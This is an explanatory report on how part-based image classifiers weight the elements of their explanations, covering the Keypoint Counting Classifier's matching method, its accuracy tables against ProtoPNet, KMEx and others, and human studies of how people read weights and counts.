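# Equal weighting and importance weighting of the parts of an explanation

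## Explanations built from parts, and what a weight does

An image classifier is a program that assigns a photograph to one class from a fixed list, such as one of 200 bird species. Most current classifiers are neural networks with millions of adjustable numbers, and nobody can tell how a network gets from pixels to a species by reading those numbers. Some classifiers are therefore designed so that people can follow their decisions. They compare the photograph with a stock of parts, such as a beak of a certain shape or a bar of colour on the wing, and add up the evidence from the matching parts for each species. The list of matches serves as the explanation. Each unit of such a list, whether a matched image part, a measured feature or a checklist item, is an explanation element, or element for short.

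The designer of such a classifier must decide how much each element counts. Under equal weighting, every element of a class has the same weight. In the simplest case, each match adds one point, and a reader can check the decision by counting. Under importance weighting, each element has its own weight, which may differ from class to class. For example, a beak found in only one species can count for more than a brown wing found in forty.

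### Explanations built in and explanations added

An engineer who wants an explanation can train an opaque network and then run a second procedure that describes what the network seems to do. The result is called a post-hoc explanation. Alternatively, the engineer can build a self-explainable model, whose own decision procedure is readable and serves as the explanation. *A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks* (Ji, Sun and colleagues, 2025) calls such models self-interpretable and distinguishes the two approaches by when the explanation appears. A self-interpretable network produces its prediction and explanation together, while a post-hoc method needs a separate explainer for a network that has already finished training.

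An explanation's fidelity is how closely it matches what a named model computes. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that post-hoc explanations of opaque models can never have perfect fidelity. If an explanation matched the model's computation completely, it would be the model, and nobody would need the original. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong in one case out of ten, and the reader cannot tell which. Even an explanation that reproduces the model's predictions well may misrepresent how the model makes them. In Rudin's example, a model uses age and criminal history to predict whether a released prisoner will be arrested again. Both correlate with race in the data, so a second model could reproduce the predictions fairly well with a rule about race, even though the first model never uses race.

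For images, a common post-hoc explanation is a saliency map, which highlights the regions that most influenced the output. Rudin prints two saliency maps for the same photograph of an animal, one for the label "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute", and they look essentially the same. The maps show where the relevant pixels are, but not what the network did with them.

A part-based classifier avoids this problem at its last step, because the sum that decides the class is also the one shown as the explanation. The steps before it remain opaque. *This looks like what?* (Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 53 papers on such classifiers, notes that a match between an image patch and a stored part does not reveal whether shape, colour or texture produced it. People also fail to see a likeness in many pairs that a model scores as highly similar. "Self-explainable" therefore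 describes only the last step, which is the one that uses the weights.

### Where the parts come from

Before any classification, a neural network called the backbone turns the image into features, which are numbers that later steps can use. For years the backbone was usually a convolutional network, which slides small filters across the image; ResNet-50 is a common example. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer et al., 2020) showed that a transformer, the standard design for language models, can do the same work when it receives the image as a sequence of patches. A vision transformer turns each patch into a token, a list of numbers that describes the patch in the context of the rest of the image.

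The system in *Part-Set Prototypes for Explainable Mountain Gazelles Sex Classification* (2026) divides photographs of 224 by 224 pixels into 14 rows of 14 patches, giving 196 tokens of 1,024 numbers each. Its backbone is DINOv3, a large pretrained vision transformer, which is frozen, meaning it was not trained further. Vision transformers commonly have one more token, the classification token, which summarises the whole image. This token is useful for prediction but hard to use in an explanation, because its contents don't correspond to a particular place in the image. *DINO-QPM* (Zimmermann, Norrenbrock and Rosenhahn, 2026) therefore discards it and builds its features from the patches alone.

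A prototype is a stored training image, or part of one, that the program compares with new images. ProtoPNet, published in 2019, established the basic design for prototypes of parts, and Elhadri and colleagues describe how it works. The backbone turns a photograph into a grid of feature vectors, and each prototype is a vector of the same length. The program computes the similarity between every prototype and every position on the grid, then keeps only the highest value for each prototype. At intervals during training, the program sets each prototype equal to the nearest patch from a training image, so that it has a picture of the part to show. The final layer multiplies each retained similarity by a class weight and adds the products to get a score for the class.

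### The photographs

Most tests of part-based classifiers use fine-grained data, where the classes resemble one another and small parts distinguish them. The usual choice is CUB-200 (also CUB-2011), which has 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, annotated with visible attributes. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) uses 112 of these attributes, such as wing colour and beak shape, as the elements of a classifier. Stanford Cars has 196 models of car, with 8,144 photographs for training and 8,041 for testing. Oxford Pets covers breeds of cats and dogs. ImageNet is far larger and more general, and its standard version has 1,000 classes and about 1.28 million training images.

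TravelingBirds is a version of CUB-200 designed to mislead classifiers. *QPM* (Norrenbrock, Kaiser and colleagues, 2025) explains that each species appears in front of one fixed type of scenery in the training photographs, while the scenery in the test photographs is random. A classifier that has learned the scenery instead of the bird will do very well in training and then fail on the test photographs, and a readable explanation should give a person the chance to notice this beforehand.

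### Weight, activation and contribution

Nearly all the classifiers in question end in the same formula. The score of class $c$ is

$$y_c = \sum_j w_{cj} f_j$$

where $j$ runs over the elements. The number $f_j$ is the activation of element $j$, that is, how strongly the program detects it in the photograph at hand. The weight $w_{cj}$ is how much element $j$ counts towards class $c$. The product of the two is the contribution, the amount that the element actually adds to the score for this photograph. The class with the highest score wins. Some models also add a constant for each class, a bias, which has nothing to do with the photograph.

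Activations change with every photograph but are the same for all classes, while weights stay fixed after training and may differ between classes. A contribution is a weight times a value, but the weight alone is easily mistaken for the contribution, a mistake that long predates neural networks. Rousseeuw (2024), in *Explainable Linear and Generalized Linear Models by the Predictions Plot*, gives a formula for a car's horsepower with a coefficient of 2.466 for top speed in miles per hour, −13.13 for length in metres and 0.063 for engine size in cubic centimetres. Length has by far the largest coefficient, but an extra half metre lowers the prediction by less than 7 horsepower, while an extra 1,000 cubic centimetres of engine size raises it by 63. As Molnar points out in *Visual Interpretation*, switching from metres to centimetres changes the weight but not the contribution.

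One remedy is to multiply each coefficient by the standard deviation of its feature, a measure of how much the feature varies. In a wage example from scikit-learn's *Common pitfalls in the interpretation of coefficients of linear models*, union membership has the largest coefficient before this correction, but age, experience and education matter most after it.

Suppose a program checks a photograph of a bird for five parts, and the beak is half hidden behind a leaf. The table shows the score for one species calculated twice, with the same activations.

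| Part | Activation | Equal weight | Contribution | Class-specific weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beak | 0.3 | 1 | 0.30 | 2.0 | 0.60 |
| Crown | 0.9 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| Throat | 0.8 | 1 | 0.80 | 1.0 | 0.80 |
| Wing | 0.6 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.5 | 0.30 |
| Belly | 0.7 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.1 | 0.07 |
| **Score** | | | **2.60** | | **2.22** |

With class-specific weights, the beak has the largest weight, but the throat contributes the most because the beak is barely visible. The belly is clearly visible in the photograph but adds nothing under equal weights because it is not on this species' list. The totals, 2.60 and 2.22, are on different scales, so each can be compared only with other species' scores under the same scheme.

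To check the equal-weight score, a reader looks for four parts in the photograph, adds their four activations, and glances at the list of parts that belong to the species. The class-specific score takes five multiplications and an addition, which is tedious but not difficult. The weight of 2.0 is harder to check. It came from training, and nothing in the photograph shows that a beak should count four times as much as a wing, so the reader must either trust the weight or test it on many other photographs. Because a decision depends on comparing scores, the reader must also repeat the process for at least the runner-up, which has its own five weights.

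Equal weights make that comparison much shorter when classes have elements in common. Zimmermann and colleagues show a model in which Brewer's Blackbird and Rusty Blackbird each have five elements and share four. The shared four add the same amount to both scores and cancel, leaving one element for each class to compare. The one for Brewer's Blackbird is on the beak, where birdwatchers also look. If the weights were class-specific, each shared element would change the difference between the scores by its activation times the difference between its two weights, so the comparison would involve all six elements.

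### Equal weights and few weights

A model is sparse if it uses few elements per class. Sparsity and equal weighting both make an explanation easier to read, and designers often adopt them together, but a model can have either one alone. Norrenbrock and colleagues compared several classifiers on CUB-200, all with a ResNet-50 backbone. ProtoPool draws its prototypes from a pool that all classes share. The SLDD-Model and Q-SENN reduce the backbone's features to a small set, and QPM, the Quadratic Programming Enhanced Model, also restricts the weights to 0 or 1.

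| Model | Elements in total | Elements per class | Permitted weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | 2,048 | 2,048 | any number |
| ProtoPool | 202 | 202 | any number |
| SLDD-Model | 50 | 5, varying by class | any number |
| Q-SENN | 50 | 5, varying by class | −α, 0 or α |
| QPM | 50 | exactly 5 | 0 or 1 |

The SLDD-Model is sparse with unequal weights. Q-SENN gives its elements weights of one size, α, but some of them count against a class. The table has no model with equal weights and many elements, though one is easy to imagine: give every species a weight of 1 on its own selection of 1,000 features out of the 2,048. The weights would be as equal as QPM's, and no person would ever finish the sum. (A weight of 1 on all 2,048 features for every species would be useless in another way, as all species would get the same score.)

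Equal weights alone do not make scores comparable, either. If one species has seven elements and another has four, the first can score up to seven points and the second only up to four. A designer can correct for this with a bias, but that adds another number to explain. QPM instead gives every class exactly five elements, uses no bias, and requires each class to have a different set of five.

### A count and a sum

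The equal-weight score of 2.60 in the bird example is an unweighted sum of real-valued activations, not a count. Equal weights did not produce equal contributions, since the crown added three times as much as the beak. For the score to be a count, the activations must be 0 or 1 as well as the weights. If the program counted a part as present whenever its activation reached 0.5, the crown, throat and wing would count, the beak would not, and the species would have three points out of four. *Keypoint Counting Classifiers* (Wickstrøm, Kampffmeyer and colleagues, 2025) uses true counts, because two image points either match or do not. QPM has weights of 0 or 1, but each activation is an average over the whole image and can take any value.

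If the beak deserves double weight for every species that has it on its list, a designer limited to weights of 0 or 1 can double the beak's activation instead and get the same scores. With real-valued activations, then, an element's general importance can move from the weights into the activations, where the reader no longer sees it as a weight. Class-specific importance cannot be moved this way, because an activation is a single number for the whole photograph and cannot count double for only some species. An unweighted sum therefore rules out only class-specific importance, while a true count rules out general importance too.

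Real-valued activations can also carry information that their labels do not describe. *CBM-Bench* (Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues, 2026) examines classifiers whose elements are named concepts, such as the bird attributes in CUB-200. It measures leakage, which is how much more a predicted concept reveals about the class than the true concept would. Soft concepts, which can take any value on a scale, leaked more than hard ones, which are either 0 or 1. An activation of 0.63 for "black wing" may thus give the final layer information about the species that has little to do with black wings. But the hard versions were often less accurate and harder to train.

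Each step from free weights towards a true count, including making all the weights equal, makes the explanation easier to check but removes something the model could have used to tell classes apart.

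## A classifier that counts matching keypoints

Wickstrøm and colleagues introduced the Keypoint Counting Classifier in December 2025 to make a vision transformer self-explainable without further training. Given a photograph of a bird, the classifier returns it with a few dots, called keypoints, each matched to a point on one of a handful of labelled photographs. It counts the matches for each species and predicts the species with the most.

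Earlier part-based classifiers usually present their evidence as boxes or heatmaps. A box is rectangular, so it often covers more than the area that produced the match, and heatmaps tend to be imprecise. Textbooks on birds and human anatomy mark body parts with points instead. Wickstrøm and colleagues borrowed this idea, reasoning that people can take in only a few pieces of information at a time.

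### From a photograph to a dozen keypoints

The backbone in the main experiments is DINOv2, the predecessor of DINOv3. Its tokens describe the background as well as the bird, so a branch in one photograph could match a branch in another. The program therefore starts with a foreground mask, which marks each pixel as bird or background. Two existing networks produce the mask. Grounding DINO locates an object from a text description, and Segment Anything traces its outline. "Without training" means that nobody trains a network for the new task, although the procedure still depends on three networks that other people trained on very large collections of images.

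Next, the program divides the bird into 8 or 12 segments. The grid of tokens is much coarser than the photograph, so the program enlarges the grid and shrinks the mask to the same intermediate resolution. It then applies SLIC, an older image-processing algorithm that groups neighbouring positions with similar values. Wickstrøm and colleagues preferred SLIC to neural networks that find parts, because those networks often need training for each dataset. SLIC does not use anatomy, so a segment may be a whole head or half a wing.

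The keypoint is the centre of a segment. It only shows the reader where the segment is, because the program compares segments by their mean tokens. If segment $i$ contains $K_i$ tokens $z_t$, its description is

$$\mu_i = \frac{1}{K_i}\sum_{t \in \text{segment } i} z_t$$

This average is less local than the dot suggests, since every token also reflects the rest of the image. Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams (2026), in *Keeping Parts Honest*, painted over individual parts with a flat average colour and found that existing part-based classifiers still assigned those parts 75 to 95% of their original evidence. They did not test keypoint counting, but that method takes its tokens from the same kind of network, so a match at the beak may depend partly on the wing.

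### Mutual nearest neighbours

Each class has ten prototypes, which in this method are whole photographs. The program finds their keypoints in advance, the same way it does for a new photograph. CUB-200 has 200 species and the method uses eight segments per photograph, so there are 2,000 prototypes and 16,000 prototype keypoints.

Comparing every segment of a new photograph with all of these takes a lot of memory. The program therefore keeps only the $J$ prototypes closest to the new photograph, where $J$ is a setting that Wickstrøm and colleagues varied. A species with no prototype among the $J$ closest cannot get votes, and the keypoints don't show the reader why.

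For the remaining prototypes, the program calculates the cosine similarity between the mean token of each segment in the new photograph and that of each prototype segment. Cosine similarity depends on the angle between two vectors, and is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. A segment of the photograph and a prototype segment match if they are mutual nearest neighbours, meaning that each is the other's most similar segment. Formally, let $q_i$ be a mean token from the new photograph and $p_j$ one from a prototype. They match if

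$$p_j = \arg\max_{p}\, \cos(q_i, p) \quad\text{and}\quad q_i = \arg\max_{q}\, \cos(q, p_j)$$

where $p$ runs over the segments of all $J$ prototypes and $q$ over the segments of the new photograph. If $M$ is the set of all matches and $M_c$ the set of matches with prototypes of class $c$, the score of the class is its share of the matches:

$$\hat{y}_c = \frac{|M_c|}{|M|}$$

Dividing by $|M|$ makes the scores add up to 1 but does not change their order, so a reader can ignore it and count.

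All the prototype segments are in one pool, so each segment of the new photograph has only one nearest neighbour and can cast at most one vote. Eight segments therefore produce at most eight votes, whatever the number of classes, and at least one, because the two segments in the most similar pair are always each other's nearest neighbours. In the general formula, each prototype keypoint is an element, with an activation of 1 if it has a match and 0 otherwise. Its weight is the same fixed amount for its own class and 0 for every other. When each photograph has eight segments, a bird species has 80 elements, far more than the five that QPM allows, but the explanation stays short because at most eight can be active at once.

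The matching rule comes from template matching, the task of finding a given patch of one image in another. Oron, Dekel and colleagues (2016), in *Best-Buddies Similarity*, treat the patch and each candidate region as two sets of points and count the pairs that are mutual nearest neighbours. They too ignore how close the paired points are, though for a statistical reason. A point on a changed background may be arbitrarily far from anything in the other image, so a few such points can outweigh all the good matches in a sum of distances. Each adds at most one to a count, and nothing if it has no mutual partner. In simulations with two sets of points that had the same foreground but different backgrounds, most of the mutual pairs joined foreground points.

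This gives equal weights some support unrelated to readability, but less than it may seem. Keypoint counting has already removed most of the background, and a cosine similarity always lies between -1 and 1, so a single bad match could do only limited damage even in a weighted sum. Oron and colleagues also compare the patch with each candidate region separately, so a point can have a partner in several regions, whereas in keypoint counting each keypoint votes for only one class. If a brown wing looks nearly the same in forty species, its whole vote goes to whichever prototype happens to be closest, and that vote counts as much as one from a beak that only one species has.

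*Deep ViT Features as Dense Visual Descriptors* (2021), which Wickstrøm and colleagues cite for the finding that tokens capture object parts, includes a test of matching accuracy on 360 pairs of photographs in which people had marked corresponding points. Matching by tokens from a late layer of the transformer put 46% of the points close enough to the right place, compared with 61% for a system trained with supervision. Backbones have improved since then. In a comparison of plain nearest-neighbour matching in *Manifold Embedding of Deep Image Features for Image Matching* (2026), DINOv2 matched 67.0% of points correctly on average and DINOv3 matched 79.9%. Because keypoint counting needs no training, a user could switch to the newer backbone fairly easily. Better matching would not necessarily improve classification, because a network that always pairs a beak with a beak may still be unable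 to tell one species' beak from another's.

### A vote between three species

Suppose a photograph has eight segments and the $J$ closest prototypes belong to species A, B and C. The program does not name the segments, but names make the example easier to follow. The numbers are invented.

| Segment in the photograph | Most similar prototype segment | Similarity | Mutual? | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
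| Beak | Beak, first photograph of A | 0.91 | yes | A |
| Crown | Crown, first photograph of A | 0.84 | yes | A |
| Throat | Throat, second photograph of A | 0.80 | yes | A |
| Breast | Breast, photograph of B | 0.78 | yes | B |
| Belly | Breast, photograph of B | 0.70 | no | none |
| Wing | Wing, photograph of B | 0.82 | yes | B |
| Tail | Tail, photograph of C | 0.66 | yes | C |
| Legs | Tail, photograph of C | 0.52 | no | none |

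The belly is not counted because the breast of B resembles the breast in the new photograph more than it resembles the belly. The legs are left out for the same reason, since the tail is the better match. That leaves six matches: three for A, two for B and one for C. The scores are therefore 0.50, 0.33 and 0.17, and the program chooses A. A reader can check this by looking at the four prototype photographs and counting the matches.

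The count does not show how close the result was. Suppose the best-matching throat among B's prototypes had a similarity of 0.79, just below the 0.80 for A. If the two similarities were swapped, the throat would vote for B, and B would win by three votes to two.

Now suppose the throat has no mutual partner. A and B then have two votes each and C has one, so the scores are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. Wickstrøm and colleagues give no rule for breaking a tie. A typical program would return whichever species comes first in its list, which is unrelated to the bird. It could instead add up the similarities, which would favour A by 1.75 to 1.60, but then a reader could no longer check the answer by counting alone. Ties are probably not rare, because similar classes share at most eight or twelve votes.

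### Accuracy with and without training

Wickstrøm and colleagues tested the classifier on CUB-200, Stanford Cars and Oxford Pets, and compared it with eight other self-explainable models. Most are related to ProtoPNet. ProtoTree arranges its prototypes in a decision tree, PIP-Net uses a small number of image patches, and ST-ProtoPNet is a later variant of ProtoPNet. ProtoS-ViT and ViT-NeT add trained layers to a vision transformer.

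The closest comparison is KMEx, which also needs no training. Gautam, Boubekki and colleagues (2023), in *Prototypical Self-Explainable Models Without Re-training*, built it by replacing the last step of an existing classifier. KMEx describes each image by a single vector. It groups the training images of each class with k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, and uses the centre of each group as a prototype. A new image gets the class of the nearest prototype, and the user sees the training image closest to that prototype.

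The table gives accuracies in percent. The last column shows the average number of prototype images a user must inspect for one decision on CUB-200. The transformer models use DINOv2 unless the table names another backbone.

| Model | Trained for the dataset | CUB-200 | Cars | Pets | Images to inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | backbone and classifier | 79.2 | 86.1 | – | 2,000 |
| ProtoTree | backbone and classifier | 82.2 | 86.6 | – | 8.3 |
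| ProtoPool | backbone and classifier | 85.5 | 88.9 | – | 202 |
| PIP-Net | backbone and classifier | 84.3 | 88.2 | 92.0 | 4.0 |
| ProtoS-ViT | classifier | 85.2 | 93.5 | 95.2 | 6.0 |
| ViT-NeT | classifier | 91.6 | 93.6 | – | – |
| ST-ProtoPNet | classifier | 86.1 | 92.7 | – | – |
| KMEx | nothing | 85.0 | 59.4 | 94.0 | 1.0 |
| Keypoint counting | nothing | 82.2 | 44.8 | 90.0 | 2.2 |
| KMEx with CLIP | nothing | 61.0 | 68.3 | 75.0 | – |
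| Keypoint counting with CLIP | nothing | 57.6 | 64.0 | 75.4 | – |
| Keypoint counting with named parts | nothing | 82.7 | – | – | 3 |

On birds, keypoint counting does better than ProtoPNet and as well as ProtoTree, although unlike them it was not trained on the dataset. The comparison is rough because ProtoPNet and ProtoTree also had older, convolutional backbones. The explanations are short on all three datasets, averaging 2.3 images on both Cars and Pets.

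Accuracy on Cars is only 44.8%. That is far above chance, which is about 0.5%, but every trained model in the table reaches at least 86%. KMEx also does badly on Cars. Wickstrøm and colleagues conclude that supervision is still necessary when classes differ only in highly specific features.

The results with CLIP, a backbone trained on images and their captions, support this reading. Changing from DINOv2 to CLIP raises the accuracy of keypoint counting by 19 points on Cars but lowers it by 25 on CUB-200 and by 15 on Pets. The weights cannot account for these differences, because every keypoint had the same weight with both backbones. The reason may be that captions on the web name a car's make and model more often than a bird's species.

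For the version with named parts, Wickstrøm and colleagues replaced SLIC with VLParts, a network that divides an image into parts and labels each one in words. The reader can then see that a beak has matched a beak, without guessing what a dot refers to. Accuracy on CUB-200 is half a point higher than with SLIC, and the explanations are slightly longer. Crude segments therefore do not seem to limit the classifier's accuracy much, at least on birds.

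### What the scores do not measure

With DINOv2, KMEx beats keypoint counting by 2.8 points on CUB-200, 14.6 on Cars and 4.0 on Pets. With CLIP, its lead on Cars shrinks to 4.3 points, and keypoint counting is slightly ahead on Pets. Equal weighting doesn't explain KMEx's lead, because KMEx has no importance weights either. It looks for the one nearest prototype, and no prototype counts for more than another. The two methods differ in almost everything else: KMEx compares whole images instead of segments, has no foreground mask, and decides by distance instead of a vote. Any of these differences could produce the gap.

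The low score on Cars also doesn't show how much accuracy is lost by using equal weights, because both training-free methods depend on a backbone that already places images of the same class close together. Gautam and colleagues tested KMEx on seven datasets, from handwritten digits to celebrity faces, and its accuracy stayed within 0.3 points of the original network's. Those networks had learned the classes they were tested on, while DINOv2 never learned to separate car models. Its features do contain the necessary information, since classifiers trained on them reach about 93%. A model with equal weights can use that information too. Zimmermann and colleagues trained a small network between a frozen DINOv2 and a final layer with weights of 0 and 1, and their model was more accurate than a linear probe, a single layer of freely fitted weights on the frozen features.

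To measure how much equal weighting reduces accuracy, one would keep the segments and matches fixed, replace the count with a weighted sum, and compare the results. Wickstrøm and colleagues did not do this. Fitting the weights would mean that the method was no longer free of training. A separate weight for every prototype keypoint on CUB-200 would require fitting 16,000 numbers, more than the dataset has photographs. One weight for each kind of part in each species would be more manageable, but it would require segments that correspond to the same part in every photograph. VLParts may be able to provide them, while SLIC does not.

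### Why every keypoint counts the same

Wickstrøm and colleagues say they use equal weights so that a reader only needs to be able to count to understand the explanation. They acknowledge that this ignores how some keypoints matter more than others to a particular class, and give the example of a bird with a highly distinctive beak.

They consider two remedies. The first is to weight each match by the distance between its two keypoints. They call this straightforward but deliberately avoid it, because the user would have to assess "an arbitrary weighting factor without an inherent meaning" and the decision would become much less intuitive. The second is to find the keypoints that are specific to a class and remove those that many classes share. Every remaining keypoint would still count as one. They consider this difficult and leave it to future research.

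The objection to distance weighting is reasonable, but it does not address whether the beak should count for more than other parts. A distance measures how well two segments match in one photograph, so in the terms used here it would be an activation. How much beaks matter for identifying a species is their class-specific importance. In the invented example, distance weighting would count the tail for less than the beak only because this tail matched poorly. A common brown wing that matched perfectly would outweigh a rare beak seen from a bad angle. Wickstrøm and colleagues therefore argue against a kind of weight that would not have solved their problem anyway. They do not discuss weights fitted to reflect how well a part separates the classes.

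Tomczyk and colleagues built a classifier that weights each part by the share of the object it covers, so a reader can roughly check a weight by looking at the photograph. These weights don't measure importance, though. A beak would get a low weight because it is small, however distinctive it is.

*AtomEx* (Tredowicz, Struski and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to what the beak requires. It uses a scorecard to explain a frozen vision transformer's decisions about one class at a time. Image regions such as wheels or windows earn whole-number points if they cover enough of the photograph, and the answer is yes if the total reaches a fixed score. On the card for school buses, a photograph needs 5 points. Roof signs and yellow panels are worth 4 points each, while wheels and dark glass are worth 2 each, so wheels and glass together are not enough. The difference makes sense because wheels appeared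 in 78% of the photographs of other road vehicles and dark glass in 63%, while roof signs appeared in 9% and yellow panels in 11%. If each region earned one point, wheels and dark glass would count as much towards a school bus as roof signs and yellow panels.

Adding 4 and 2 is hardly more difficult than counting, so unequal weights can be readable. However, a scorecard is used for an easier task than keypoint counting. It only determines whether an image belongs to a single class, and each class has its own regions and points, so a reader cannot compare the totals of two classes. The cards also often fail to distinguish similar classes, which nearly every decision requires in a dataset of 200 bird species. Across twenty randomly chosen classes, they correctly rejected only 62% of the images from the five classes most similar to the target.

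No later version of keypoint counting seems to test weights or remove shared keypoints. *Kristoffer Wickstrøm*, the first author's staff page at UiT The Arctic University of Norway, lists the author's 50 latest publications up to September 2026 but includes neither the original paper nor a successor.

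## Whether counting is easier for people to follow

Wickstrøm and colleagues argue for equal weights on the grounds that anyone who can count can follow the explanation. This argument depends on three premises: that people can keep only a few items in mind at once, that weights need interpretation and counts do not, and that a reader who can redo the calculation will notice when the model is wrong. Experiments bear on all three, although few were designed with equal weights in mind.

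### How many items people can keep in mind

The number most often quoted is seven. Miller (1956), in *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two*, compared two limits. The span of immediate memory is the number of items a person can repeat straight after hearing them. The span of absolute judgement is the number of levels of one quality, such as loudness, that a person can tell apart without a reference. Both are about six or seven, though Miller suspected the agreement was "a pernicious, Pythagorean coincidence". People can also remember more by grouping items into larger units, or chunks. An experienced birdwatcher may remember a sparrow's head as one chunk, while a beginner has to remember the crown, beak and throat separately.

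Later estimates are lower. *Real-time learning of predictive recognition categories that chunk sequences of items* reports that the psychologist Nelson Cowan put the limit at four items, give or take one, when people cannot group the items or get much help from long-term memory. Researchers still disagree about how to define and measure the limit, according to *Modelling Working Memory Capacity*, but many accept that attention can keep only a small number of chunks active.

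Eight matching keypoints exceed Cowan's estimate, while QPM's five elements just fit. But these limits apply to what a person has to hold in memory, and an explanation stays on the screen. The reader only has to remember a running total for each class, whether they count matches or add up weighted contributions, though the weighted sum takes harder arithmetic. The limits are therefore a reason to use few elements, whether or not they are weighted equally.

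Equal weights may help more when readers can no longer see the explanation. In *Working Memory Capacity Limits Memory for Bindings*, Oberauer (2019) had people remember lists of words and then tested them on one word from each list. People made more errors on longer lists, mostly by choosing another word from the same list and very rarely by choosing one from outside it. They remembered the words but lost track of which belonged where. A reader remembering a weighted model must likewise remember which weight belongs to which part, which is unnecessary if all the weights are equal.

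*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) directly tested whether people find a model with fewer elements easier to follow. In four experiments, 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear formula. Some got a formula with two features, which added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot, and others got one with eight features. Half of each group could see the coefficients. The formulas gave the same rounded predictions for nearly all the apartments, so only the presentation differed.

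In the first two experiments, participants guessed what the formula would predict before they saw its answer. Errors were smallest among people who saw two coefficients, larger among those who saw none, and largest among those who saw eight.

Other studies found no effect of length, though they used different tasks or smaller ranges. Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026), in *Rules or Weights?*, tested 340 people on explanations of a classifier and found no significant difference between short and long versions. The explanations that used weights had either three or six of them. *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (2020) asked people to pick the more accurate of two models and found no evidence that the number of features in the explanation mattered.

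### What readers make of a weight

Before their main test, Rawshan and colleagues asked 24 students to think aloud while predicting a classifier's decisions about wines or mushrooms. The weight-based explanations showed six attributes, each with a value and a number to multiply it by. Some students multiplied and added roughly, skipping the small terms. One of them found the sum too hard whenever the total was close to zero, where getting it right matters most. Others ignored the size of the weights, noting only whether each was positive or negative, and judged by eye whether the attribute's value was high or low. They replaced the importance weights with something close to equal ones, although some made adjustments after seeing the classifier's answers.

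To estimate how well each approach worked, the researchers fitted a computer simulation of human reasoning to the answers from the main test. On wines, using only the signs gave 73.3% correct predictions, while rough arithmetic gave 48.1%, no better than chance. On mushrooms, where the numbers were smaller, arithmetic did better than signs, with 62.7% against 52.8%. People who had learned the weights did about equally well whether or not the weights were on the screen. Rawshan and colleagues conclude that weights are easy to remember. People may instead have made little use of the exact numbers, even when they could see them.

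Part of the difficulty is the multiplication. Contributions don't require it, and they seem easier to read. In *CoAX*, the same team (Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026) interviewed 20 students and then tested 335 people online. One group saw a bar for each attribute, whose length and direction showed how far the attribute pushed the decision towards either label. Another saw only each attribute's importance, without a direction, and a third saw no explanation.

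All the students interviewed about the directional bars roughly added them up, usually starting with the largest. One did this by checking which colour there was more of. People shown importance scores without a direction used three strategies. One was a misreading, in which people looked for patterns in the scores and ignored the attributes' values. In the online test, people with directional bars did slightly better than those with plain importance scores and significantly better than those with no explanation. Readers can therefore make sense of unequal amounts without a count, as long as the display shows contributions and their direction.

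How a program displays the amounts also matters. Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022), in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, studied colour, the most common choice for text. They showed 50 people 150 sentences from reviews, shading each word red according to its supposed importance to a model. The participants rated the importance of one word per sentence from 1 to 7. The researchers had chosen the shades at random so that any influence of the words themselves on the ratings would stand out.

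The 7,500 ratings mostly followed the colour, but several irrelevant things shifted them. Among words of the same shade, longer ones got higher ratings, up to about eight letters, probably because their coloured area was larger. Words in long sentences got lower ratings, and emotionally charged words got higher ones. A word also seemed less important to participants if others in the sentence were darker. One participant explained a rating of 3 by saying the word looked like the third darkest. A second study in German, with 25 people and a fact-checking task, confirmed the effects of word length and sentence length. *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (2023), a follow-up, found that adjacent words also influence the ratings.

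If the same is true of images, a heatmap will make a wing look more important than a beak because the wing is larger. Keypoints avoid this because every dot is the same size, but unequal weights can avoid it too. In a third study, with 60 people, Schuff and colleagues replaced the shading with bars above the words. The effect of word length disappeared, although the effect of a word's rank within the sentence did not. The results are therefore a stronger argument against colour than against importance weights.

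Readers also have to interpret a plain mark. Schuff and colleagues argue, without testing it, that readers of highlighted text ask who marked it and why. The marked words could be sufficient for the decision or only part of the evidence for it. Similarly, a reader of a keypoint explanation might take an unmarked belly as evidence against the species, when its segment just had no mutual partner.

Counting matches also assumes that the program's matches look like matches to the reader, and often they do not. In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) asked people to rate the similarity of image patches that two prototype-based classifiers had matched. For ProtoTree, the correlation between these ratings and the model's scores was 0.06, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none. For ProtoPNet, the correlations were negative but not significantly different from zero.

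### The keypoint study

Wickstrøm and colleagues tested their explanations on 51 people, who had medium to high expertise in AI but knew little about birds (1.51 on a scale from 1 to 5). They compared keypoint counting with KMEx, which showed a similar training image with a heatmap, and PIP-Net, which drew boxes around matching patches. They prepared six correct and six incorrect classifications for each method, and each participant saw three of these at random. Participants first heard a short lecture on the methods, and the explanations did not name the species.

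Participants used scales from 1 to 4 to rate whether the prediction was right, whether they agreed with the matches or the heatmap, and how easy the explanation was to understand. A rating of 3 or 4 on whether the prediction was right counted as accepting it. At the end, participants chose the method they liked best.

| | PIP-Net | KMEx | Keypoint counting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions accepted | 77.92% | 85.71% | 88.16% |
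| Incorrect predictions recognised | 46.05% | 35.53% | 35.06% |
| Quality when the prediction was correct | 3.06 | 2.84 | 3.34 |
| Quality when it was incorrect | 2.70 | 2.50 | 3.10 |
| Ease of understanding when correct | 2.53 | 2.99 | 3.05 |
| Ease of understanding when incorrect | 2.51 | 2.78 | 2.81 |
| Preferred by | 17.6% | 41.2% | 41.2% |

Keypoints got significantly higher quality ratings than PIP-Net's boxes and KMEx's heatmaps. They were also significantly easier to understand than the boxes, but not than the heatmaps. People accepted correct predictions significantly more often with keypoints than with PIP-Net. The differences in recognising incorrect predictions were not significant.

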